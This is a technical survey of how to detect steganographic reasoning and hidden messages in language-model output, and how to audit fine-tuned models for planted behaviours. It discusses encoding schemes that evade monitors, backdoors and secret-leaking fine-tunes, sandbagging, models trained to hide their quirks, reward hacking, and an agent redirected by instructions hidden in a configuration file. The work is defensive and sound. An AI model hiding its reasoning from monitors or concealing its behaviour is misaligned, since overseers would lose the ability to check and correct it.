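*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused behaviors. Encoded reasoning is unreadable but isn't disguised as ordinary text. In steganographic messaging, a model hides a value it already has, such as a number from its prompt, in normal-looking text. In steganographic reasoning, the model computes something new inside text that reads as an answer to a different question. It has to hide each intermediate result and then read it back to take the next step.

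Encoded reasoning in invented words or odd symbols usually has a high log-loss. For messaging and steganographic reasoning, the score depends on how the hiding changes the text. If a model puts random words in bold, the reference model assigns the formatting marks a low probability, and a windowed score may pick them up. But if the hidden content only determines choices that would otherwise be arbitrary, the score stays the same. Suppose an agent has to name a temporary file, and the reference model assigns each of 16 names a probability of 1/16. The name has a log-loss of 2.77 nats whether the agent picked it at random or to record a number.

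Log-loss cannot distinguish hidden messages from steganographic reasoning, because it depends only on the text and not on whether the agent used the text to compute anything.

### Cachin's definition of security

The standard illustration of steganography is the "prisoners' problem". Two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads, and they fail as soon as the warden suspects a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for a letter. Either it came from C, the distribution of innocent text, or it came from S, the distribution of text that carries messages. A system is ε-secure if

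KL(C||S) ≤ ε.

This limits the warden's accuracy, much as the general bound on test errors does. If the warden never accuses an innocent writer, the miss rate is at least 2^−ε, where ε is in bits. For a divergence of 0.1 bits per letter, that is at least 93% of the letters with messages. But divergence adds up over independent letters. If the prisoners hide messages in either all of 100 letters or none, the total divergence is 10 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to about 0.1%.

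When the divergence is zero, C and S are identical, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. Any test that uses only the text then flags letters with hidden messages exactly as often as innocent ones, so a test that catches 30% of the messages also flags 30% of the innocent letters. Collecting more letters or using a better reference model does not make the test better than guessing.

Some papers, such as *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), reverse the order of the divergence and use KL(S||C). If one version is zero, so is the other, but otherwise they can differ greatly. The same paper gives a second common definition, which requires only that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of text with more than a negligible advantage.

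Perfectly secure systems for hiding messages exist in theory. Cachin constructs some for known distributions of innocent text that meet certain conditions. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) covers sources with a limited memory of what came before, provided that the hidden message already looks like random noise, as encrypted data does. Real prose fits these assumptions poorly, but text from a language model fits them better because the model computes an exact probability for every possible next token. All of this work also assumes that an observer reads the text but does not alter it.

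The entropy of the innocent text limits how much a perfectly secure system can hide. If an agent's text has 0.5 nats of entropy per token, 1,000 tokens can hide at most about 720 bits, which is enough for several passwords but not for a long plan.

Cachin also warns that the theory depends on an accurate model of innocent text. An encrypted message is perfectly secure if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, but no warden would let them do that. For an agent, C is the distribution of what it would have written with nothing to hide. Nobody has that distribution, so the base model is only a substitute. A hidden message could therefore be likely under the base model but unusual for the agent, or the reverse.

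### What the perplexity bound covers

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, study an attacker who fine-tunes a model to leak secrets from its prompts. An organization runs the model on private data and publishes its output, and the attacker recovers a secret from the model's choice of tokens. In their analysis, the vocabulary has n groups, and the group that each token belongs to conveys log2 n bits. They prove that

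perplexity ≥ 2^((n−1)/n).

The proof assumes that the secret makes every group equally likely and that the altered model always writes its most probable token. With n groups, the base model's most probable token is in the required group with probability 1/n. The altered model can then give that token a probability of 1, for a log-loss of zero. Otherwise, the altered model must make some other token at least as probable, so the base model's most probable token gets a probability of at most ½ and a log-loss of at least ln 2. Averaging the two cases and taking the exponential gives the bound, which is 1.41 for two groups and approaches 2 as the number of groups grows.

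The theorem gives a lower bound on the altered model's perplexity on the token the base model rates most likely. Westphal and colleagues interpret this bound and a similar one on KL divergence as showing that a model can hide large amounts of data while both measures stay in the normal range for fine-tuning.

That inference is too strong for a likelihood detector, which instead scores the altered model's tokens under the base model. If 1,024 groups are equally likely and the model writes a different token for each, the written token has an entropy of 6.9 nats. Expected log-loss is entropy plus KL divergence, so it is at least 6.9 nats under any reference model that can't predict the secret. That is a perplexity of at least 1,024, which would stand out in most prose. With two groups, the minimum is 0.69 nats, which is well within the range of ordinary text.

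The KL example has a similar problem. It gives a minimum KL divergence of about 0.026 nats for hiding 10 bits per token, but it assumes that the required token is always the base model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3. With 1,024 equally likely groups, that would happen about once in 1,024 tokens. If the base model instead spreads its remaining 0.2 of probability evenly over the most likely tokens of the other groups, the same formula gives about 1.2 nats per token.

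Westphal and colleagues' practical conclusion is better supported, because it also rests on experiments at one bit per token. Fine-tuning of any kind shifts a model's distribution, so a difference between the base model and the tuned model is not evidence of a hidden channel. The leaking models conveyed an entire 32-bit secret in 9% to 78% of held-out tests, depending on the model and the training. Perplexity and KL divergence rose, but the researchers judged the increases typical of heavy fine-tuning.

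Models trained only to leak secrets scored 9 to 33 percentage points lower, on average, on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, a drop that a customer would probably notice. When ordinary instructions made up a quarter of the training data, the drop was 3 to 12 points in three of the four training setups, and the leak still worked.

Westphal and colleagues instead propose training simple classifiers to predict the hidden bits from the model's internal activations. In most setups, the classifiers were right 95% to 100% of the time at the final layer of the leaking models, compared with about 60% for base models. This method requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of how the attacker grouped the tokens. A second version does not require knowing the grouping, but its signal was weaker.

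### What models can hide

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used prompts to test messaging and steganographic reasoning separately. In the messaging test, 34 models answered a simple opinion question while encoding a given sequence of digits in the first letters of their sentences. Many models scored close to zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly encoded 92% of the numbers in four-digit sequences, 79% in eight-digit sequences and 12% in 50-digit sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the monitor and seeing only the question and answer, missed at least 88% of the encoded answers from each of the three frontier models for which Karpov analyzed detection.

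In the reasoning test, five models tried to solve arithmetic, equation or maze problems inside an answer to an unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could solve with ordinary written reasoning but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor did not catch it, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 periods, which give a model extra computation but no place to write its reasoning. No model succeeded on more than 11% of any type of problem, and most combinations of model and problem type had no successes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing periods but not through undetected hidden reasoning, and none the other way around.

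Prompting may not bring out an ability that training could create, so Schulz and colleagues also trained models to do each task. The hidden task was to track something, such as a running sum or the position of a ball in a shell game, through a series of steps. They turned off the models' separate reasoning, so the models could write things down only in the visible answer.

A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. It never reliably learned steganographic reasoning in answers to math questions. After 760 steps, it encoded 69% of the intermediate values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

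Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of the hidden text did better. The table shows how many training steps each model took to encode 95% of the values correctly. For encoded reasoning, no model took more than 200 steps.

| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
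| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

In the prompting and RL tests, the models that failed usually got the first few values right and then guessed. They had probably worked out those values internally and only written them down, which is messaging. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because they must decode the last value, compute the next, encode it and continue the innocent text, all while producing a single token. They did not test this explanation.

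Steganographic reasoning did succeed with one kind of innocent task, in which the model tries several ways of packing a bag and keeps the best. It doesn't matter much which packings the model tries, so the choice can record a hidden value. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do this from a prompt alone. It encoded all 24 steps correctly and got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. With RL, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% encoding accuracy within about 20 steps. When the reward depended only on the final answer, this smaller model stayed at chance. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with that reward began using the encoding from its prompt and reached 100% by step 30.

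Schulz and colleagues tested whether the trained models were using their hidden notes by changing one value partway through. The Qwen model trained with RL on the packing task carried the error forward, which suggests it was reading the notes.

The packing result matters for likelihood detectors, because log-loss reveals least when a choice is arbitrary. Schulz and colleagues point out that real agents make many such choices, for instance when they name variables. They still consider their results reassuring overall, since steganographic reasoning was much harder to learn than its two components. But they tested frontier models only with prompts, and in the packing tests the more capable models were the ones that succeeded. Neither study included a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. (Encodings can also arise without anyone asking for them, when training penalizes what a model writes.)

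### The steganographic gap

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) test a text's effects rather than its wording. Hidden content normally has a purpose, so it should help its intended reader do something. They call this reader the receiver and compare it with a sentinel, which is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. If an agent is hiding its reasoning from a monitor, the receiver is the agent itself.

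The auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score it, such as accuracy. Each reader attempts the task with and without the text. The text's usefulness to a reader is

I = score with the text − score without it,

and the steganographic gap is I(receiver) − I(sentinel). Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives the share of the text's usefulness that the sentinel can't get at. Suppose both readers score 50% without the text, and with it the receiver scores 90% and the sentinel 60%. The gap is 30 percentage points, or 0.75 of the text's usefulness to the receiver.

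This method needs no model of innocent text, so in principle it works even on a perfectly secure message. The gap depends more on how useful the message is than on its size, so a single hidden bit that decides the answer produces a large gap, even though it may not change the log-loss.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use four code words for heads and tails while tracking coin flips. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel could decode none of the code words and 0.29 when it could decode two. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero. In another test, with a model that used two code words, the gap shrank as the sentinel got more time to reason, because it began to decipher the code.

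The result depends heavily on which task the auditor chooses. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in written solutions to math problems but left the numbers alone. The gap for finding the answer stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough to find it. The researchers had also inserted remarks about being tested into some of the solutions, and the gap for noticing those remarks rose sharply. An auditor who checked only the math would have missed them.

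The method also needs access to the receiver. In the attack that Westphal and colleagues studied, the receiver is an outsider with a secret key, so the organization under attack could not run the comparison. If the receiver is the agent, it might deliberately do badly on the auditor's task. The auditor also has to be able to replay the text safely. Finally, the hidden content has to affect the task at hand, so an instruction to act next month would produce no gap today.

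A positive gap can be a false alarm if the sentinel is less able than the receiver or unfamiliar with its style. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. A gap of zero doesn't mean a text is harmless. The same researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The sentinel could predict the loan decision from the tone as well as the receiver could, so there was no positive gap. This isn't steganography by their definition, but a bank would still want to detect it.

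### Paraphrasing

Another check is to have a separate model rewrite the text in different words. If the text becomes less useful to the agent, the original wording may have carried hidden content. Anwar and colleagues describe a version in which Anthropic fine-tunes one copy of a base model on an agent's original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then compares their performance. If the two copies perform equally well, the agent probably did not depend on a code in its wording. The test requires a paraphrase that removes any code and preserves everything else.

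Anwar and colleagues tested that requirement by fine-tuning models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries, using six codes. Nationality determined the correct loan decision, and a reader who didn't know it could be right only about 70% of the time. The receiver was always right before paraphrasing. The table shows its accuracy after paraphrasing and the steganographic gap for the original summaries.

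| Where the code was | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase | Gap before paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper or lower case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral summary or invented risks | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

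The light paraphrase fully removed only one of the six codes. The heavy one disrupted the first four but damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the light one. It sometimes replaced exact amounts with vague ones or turned annual expenses into monthly ones. A drop in performance can therefore come from lost facts instead of a lost code. Neither paraphrase had much effect on the last two codes, which were carried by the meaning of the summaries. A faithful paraphrase has to preserve meaning, so it will also preserve such a code.

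The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but the researchers had planted the codes and knew which task would reveal them. The gap for headings was too large at first because the summaries' unfamiliar style lowered the sentinel's accuracy to 48%. When the sentinel rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%.

Paraphrasing may be more useful for blocking hidden messages than for finding them. Rewriting everything one agent sends to another can disrupt many codes in formatting and word choice without first detecting them. Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap while keeping the receiver's answers the same. It nearly eliminated the gap on the coin-flip task, mostly by stating the hidden content in words the sentinel could understand.

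Likelihood scoring takes much less compute than running two readers through a task, so Anwar and colleagues suggest screening outputs with statistical tests first, then measuring the gap between the readers to examine them more closely. But a likelihood screen will miss the hidden messages that best match ordinary text, so an auditor should also measure the gap on a random sample of unflagged outputs and on those where a hidden message could do the most damage.

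## Measuring how fine-tuning has changed a model

A company that fine-tunes a model, or downloads a fine-tuned one, may want to know whether the training added unintended behavior. Scoring individual outputs can detect such behavior only after it occurs. If the company has the original model, it can compare the two models' probabilities to look for changes before the behavior occurs. Researchers call this model diffing.

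### Estimating the divergence

KL(tuned||base) is an average over everything the tuned model might write, so an auditor has to estimate it from a sample. The auditor collects prompts like those in the deployment, has the tuned model respond to each, and computes the probability of each response token under the tuned model (P) and the base model (Q). The auditor then sums log P − log Q over the tokens of each response and averages the sums to get an estimate in nats per response. To estimate KL(base||tuned), the auditor samples responses from the base model and swaps P and Q.

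This estimate is noisy. In the earlier file example, each decision contributes either +6.21 or −0.69 nats, so an estimate from 100 decisions has a standard error of about 0.35 around the true value of 2.76. An auditor with both models' full next-token distributions can compute the KL exactly at each position, which gives 2.76 whichever action the agent took. Summing these exact values along the sampled responses gives an estimate that is correct on average and usually much less noisy. Some noise remains because the divergence at later positions depends on what the model has already written.

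To track a training run, the auditor can use the same prompts for every checkpoint, so that changes in the estimate don't come from changes in the prompts. The auditor has to generate new responses from each checkpoint, because text from an older one would give the wrong average. The auditor also has to compute probabilities with the same settings used for sampling. If the responses are sampled at a low temperature but scored at the standard one, the result is not the KL of the model that users will use.

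### How an average hides a rare change

Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model by 2 nats per response on ordinary prompts, mostly in tone and formatting. On one prompt in 10,000 the shift is 200 nats, because the model now gives a completely different response. The mean is

(9,999 × 2 + 200) / 10,000 = 2.02 nats.

If the divergence on ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of 2 nats, its mean over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.06 nats, about three times the size of the change.

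The highest values are more informative than the mean because a 200-nat response would stand out, but the auditor has to try a prompt that produces it. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing every such prompt, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including one. If the behavior depends on a trigger phrase that ordinary users never type, sampling ordinary prompts will not find it.

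Grouping prompts helps when a change affects a whole topic. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that clusters prompts, generates both models' responses to them, and writes one hypothesis per cluster about how the responses differ. It then tests whether each hypothesis distinguishes the two models' responses, while controlling the share of false discoveries. Without that control, testing 1,000 unchanged clusters at a 1% error rate would produce about ten spurious differences. The comparison can be simple. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that compared outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break text or a model's internal state into interpretable features.

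KL divergence gives little weight to a rare response to ordinary prompts, even if fine-tuning has made that response much more likely. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The log-ratio is 9.2 nats, but KL multiplies it by the token's new probability, so the change adds less than 0.001 nats. The auditor can still measure the change without waiting for the token to appear, because both models assign it a probability at every position. Several methods do this by comparing the two models' probabilities without KL's weighting.

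### Diff Mining

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits in four steps:

1. Run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the tuned model's for every token in the vocabulary.
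3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count how many times each token was kept, and list the 100 most frequent.

A person or a language model then reads the list and guesses what the training was about.

One test model was fine-tuned on invented facts about baking cakes. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, even though the texts had nothing to do with baking. The average increase was 2.94, which multiplies the odds of "cake" relative to a token whose logit stayed the same by about 19. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million, this would raise it to about 19 in a million, and nobody reading the model's output would notice. "Applied", a less relevant word, had a higher logit at only 20,179 positions, with an average increase of 0.67.

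When Kocher and colleagues averaged the logit differences instead of counting, the results were noisy or empty. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because they give the same ranking at each position. The method requires both models to share a tokenizer, and a service that reveals only the five most likely tokens usually shows too little of the distribution.

A variant uses matrix factorization to group tokens that rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments. One group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

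### Comparison with activation differencing

Another approach compares the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtract the base model's activations from the tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then translate the average difference into tokens. They also add this difference to the tuned model's activations as it generates text, which pushes the text toward the subject and format of the fine-tuning data.

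Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An investigator without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this advantage. One ordinary document for every ten on the planted subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject.

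Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining and activation differencing on versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on cake-baking text, with zero to two times as much ordinary text mixed in. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an investigator given its token list described the training more accurately. They think this is because Diff Mining can pick up small but consistent changes among unlikely tokens, while activation differencing needs a strong signal.

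A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Kotlin" was among the most boosted tokens at 15% of positions, which matched a claim that reward models penalize a feature of the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" was among them at 12.5%, which matched a claim that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. The tokens it found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced color words, which matched a claim about responses in Spanish, and math problems produced "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities.

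The fraction overstates what an auditor would learn from this list, because Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to claims they already knew. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a claim about discussions of technology, and the list contained digits and words like "for" and "in". Someone who saw "chocolate" without knowing the claim would have a topic to ask about, but wouldn't know that the claim concerned recipes. The method is suited to a first pass, which is how Kocher and colleagues recommend using it.

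### Amplifying the difference

An auditor can also exaggerate the change and read what the model then writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from a company that does interpretability research, samples each token from

amplified logits = tuned logits + α × (tuned logits − base logits).

Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α at 1, the amplified probability is about one in 100. The table shows how often three small models produced an unwanted response with and without amplification.

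| Model | Response | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Model with a planted trigger | The planted phrase, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through RL | Compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

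The third result is a rough forecast, because the fully trained OLMo model did comply without amplification, in 1 of 100 responses. It also shows why the amplified rate does not estimate the real rate, as Goodfire acknowledges. Some of the "harmful" responses were only mild insults the user had asked for.

The right value of α varied from 0.3 to 20 in these experiments, and too high a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that some relevant tokens may be so unlikely that the text would become incoherent before they appeared. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

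Where amplification works, it can recover much more detail than a list of tokens. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used the same formula without the chat format, starting the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The". They tested 20 models trained on documents containing false facts. For 16 of them, a summary of 50 outputs scored at least 4 out of 5 on average, which requires several exact names, numbers or procedures. Activation differencing averaged 2.42 and scored lower on 19 of the 20 models.

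A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing in the outputs, whether the subject was cakes, drug approval or Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her, and for four of the five subjects she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. This is a harmless example of the unintended traits, learned from training data, that an auditor looks for.

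### Why planted behaviors may be too easy to find

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to these results. Their test models learned from documents that all shared one subject, so a model could lower its training loss by shifting its activations toward that subject whatever text it was given. When they removed this constant shift, the models predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. Training a model for general chat left few or no traces. A method that easily detects what narrow test models were trained on may therefore find little in a commercial model trained on thousands of different tasks.

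Diff Mining's success with mixed data partly answers this objection. But the baking facts were the only thing to find in those mixtures, whereas real fine-tuning makes many intended changes at once. Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These tokens accurately reflect the training, but tokens from an unintended behavior would have to compete with them for a place on the list.

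The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Half learned the behavior from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to it. An investigator with only chat access identified the behavior within ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents.

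None of the tools in that test compared a model with its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, adds two that do. The first subtracts the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the tuned model's, splits each matrix of differences into components ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a forum post on this method, suggests that the strongest component may contain the hidden behavior while weaker ones contain the effects of training to conceal it, though nobody has confirmed this. A model reduced in this way often described its quirks when asked about them.

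An investigator reading those answers named the behavior for 85% to 98% of the document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of the conversation-trained ones, no better than with ordinary chat. A likely reason is that the conversation-trained models were less able to report their own behavior. Before the training in concealment, they had admitted to it 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. The method also did poorly on the model with 52 planted claims, recovering none of them with one component and three with either two or three components.

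The second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences much as Goodfire does. It performed about as well as the first, and it can use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the base model. The weak results on conversation-trained models are a concern for both methods, because companies mostly train their models on demonstrations and rewards, not on documents describing the models' faults.

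*Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* tested agents that question two models and look for differences. When the change was subtle, these agents did better than agents that examined only one model. But on a model with a secret behavior, they found real differences and missed the secret, which is what an auditor would need to find. According to the post, the test model was at fault. That is possible, but an auditor of a real model would have no way to tell whether the model or the method caused the failure.

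An auditor who already suspects a particular behavior can test for it more directly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned 3% to 25% of a model's parameters toward the suspected behavior, which brought it out more strongly in models that already had it than in models that didn't. Training too many parameters erased this difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behavior from scratch.

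Kocher and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on certain tests). The audit team classified one of the five correctly, whereas calling all five honest would have given three correct answers. Sandbagging may be especially hard to detect with word lists, because a deliberately wrong answer can use the same vocabulary as an honest mistake, and the change appears only on the affected tests.

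### Large differences and important ones

An auditor with limited time might start with the models or topics that show the largest differences. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) found in *BehaviorBox* that overall perplexity is a poor guide to where those differences are. They scored about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and papers with pairs of models, then looked for groups of words in similar contexts to which one model consistently gave higher probabilities than the other.

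Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9 per word, compared with 13.9 for its chat version. Yet the chat version did better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated the two, including many about conversation and storytelling. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had the smallest perplexity gap in the study, less than 0.1, but the most groups separating them. Many of those groups concerned tabs, quotation marks and commas, so the number of groups doesn't measure the importance of the differences either.

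Perplexity can also rank a less accurate checkpoint above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows that when a new model is more confident than the old one, its perplexity will be worse unless its accuracy rises enough to compensate. Suppose the old model chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.9. Its mean log-loss is 0.325 nats. If the new model is right 95% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 0.999, its mean log-loss is 0.346 nats, so its perplexity is higher.

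*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found that the higher a model's KL from the base model on its new task, the more it forgot of its earlier abilities, whether the training was RL or supervised. A low KL is therefore some evidence that the model has kept its old skills, but it is weak evidence about new behavior on rare prompts.

A related argument is that RL adds little to what the base model can already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved at least as many problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly raised the probability of solutions the base models could already produce. *Reasoning with Sampling* supports this view, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues' results on harder problems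 are evidence against it.

Who is right may not matter much to someone checking a model's safety. If a base model takes a harmful action once in 1,000 tries and the tuned model always takes it, the base model was already capable of the action. The divergence is only 6.9 nats, or 0.007 nats per token over a 1,000-token response, but the tuned model is far more dangerous.

Goodfire's OLMo model is a real but milder example. Before RL, it refused a particular request in all 50,000 samples, but afterward it complied in 1 of 100. Even if its original chance of complying was one in a million, the divergence between the two rates is only about 0.08 nats.

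## Judging an agent's actions over a whole task

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. Reading a customer table, writing a file and uploading a file are all routine, and a reference model may give each a high probability. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a security exercise at a technology company whose agent searched code for vulnerabilities. The agent normally collected and preprocessed context, analyzed the code, ran it to test it, and then wrote a report. Testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public repository. No single step contained a suspicious string, but after reading the file, the agent wrote its report before running the tests, which could leave the report incomplete.

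### How small changes add up

Suppose the reference model deletes a backup with probability 0.1% at each step, and the agent does so with probability 2%. The divergence per step is

KL(agent||reference) = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.999) ≈ 0.04 nats.

Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one deletion is 18% for the reference model (1 − 0.999^200) and 98% for the agent (1 − 0.98^200).

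The divergence for a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the agent reaches. This is because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model chose it, so the responses cancel in the likelihood ratio. In this example the sum is 8.2 nats, enough for a fairly accurate test. A monitor that flagged runs with two or more deletions would catch 91% of the agent's runs and wrongly flag 1.7% of the reference model's, but it could not flag a run before the first deletion had happened.

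A likelihood detector adds up log-loss across a run rather than counting a chosen action. Each deletion has a log-loss of 6.9 nats, and the agent averages four per run where the reference model averages 0.2, so the run's total log-loss rises by about 26 nats. If the run contains 20,000 tokens whose log-losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the total varies by about 280 nats from run to run, which hides the deletions. The detector does much better if it scores only the choice of action, not the wording. If deleting or not deleting were the only choice at each step, the reference model's total would vary by only about 3 nats.

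### An early test with simulated policies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) presents an early direct test of whether distance from a trusted policy reveals a bad course of action. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward used in training (the proxy reward) but does badly at what its designers wanted (the true reward).

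In one of their simulations, a policy controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp. This kept highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. In another simulation, the policy sets social-distancing rules during a pandemic, and the proxy reward leaves out their political cost. A larger network imposed strict rules much earlier than a smaller one.

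For the detection task, called Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of many sizes and estimated each one's true reward. One author labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. A detector had to pick out the problematic policies, using a moderately sized policy with acceptable performance as the reference.

Their detectors ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared its action distribution with the reference policy's in the same state. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, or by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Both have a maximum, unlike KL divergence. The detector's score was either the mean of these measurements over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest).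 The table gives AUROCs.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
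| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The scores run from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.89. Every detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task (the 0.60 in the last row is 0.595 before rounding). Summarizing by the range worked best on the pandemic task, perhaps because the bad policies there differed sharply at only a few decisions, and a mean would dilute those differences. But someone facing a new kind of misbehavior would not know in advance which summary to use.

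These numbers are also imprecise. The first task has seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so reordering one pair changes the AUROC by almost 5 points. Later researchers have used the same simulations mostly to study how to prevent reward hacking during training, and they don't seem to have published new detection scores on Polynomaly.

### States as well as actions

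The Polynomaly detectors asked what the reference policy would do in the situations the unknown policy had reached. They did not ask how unusual those situations were. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this matters more. They compare policies by their occupancy measures, where a policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there over a whole run:

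μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum over steps t of γ^t × [1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0].

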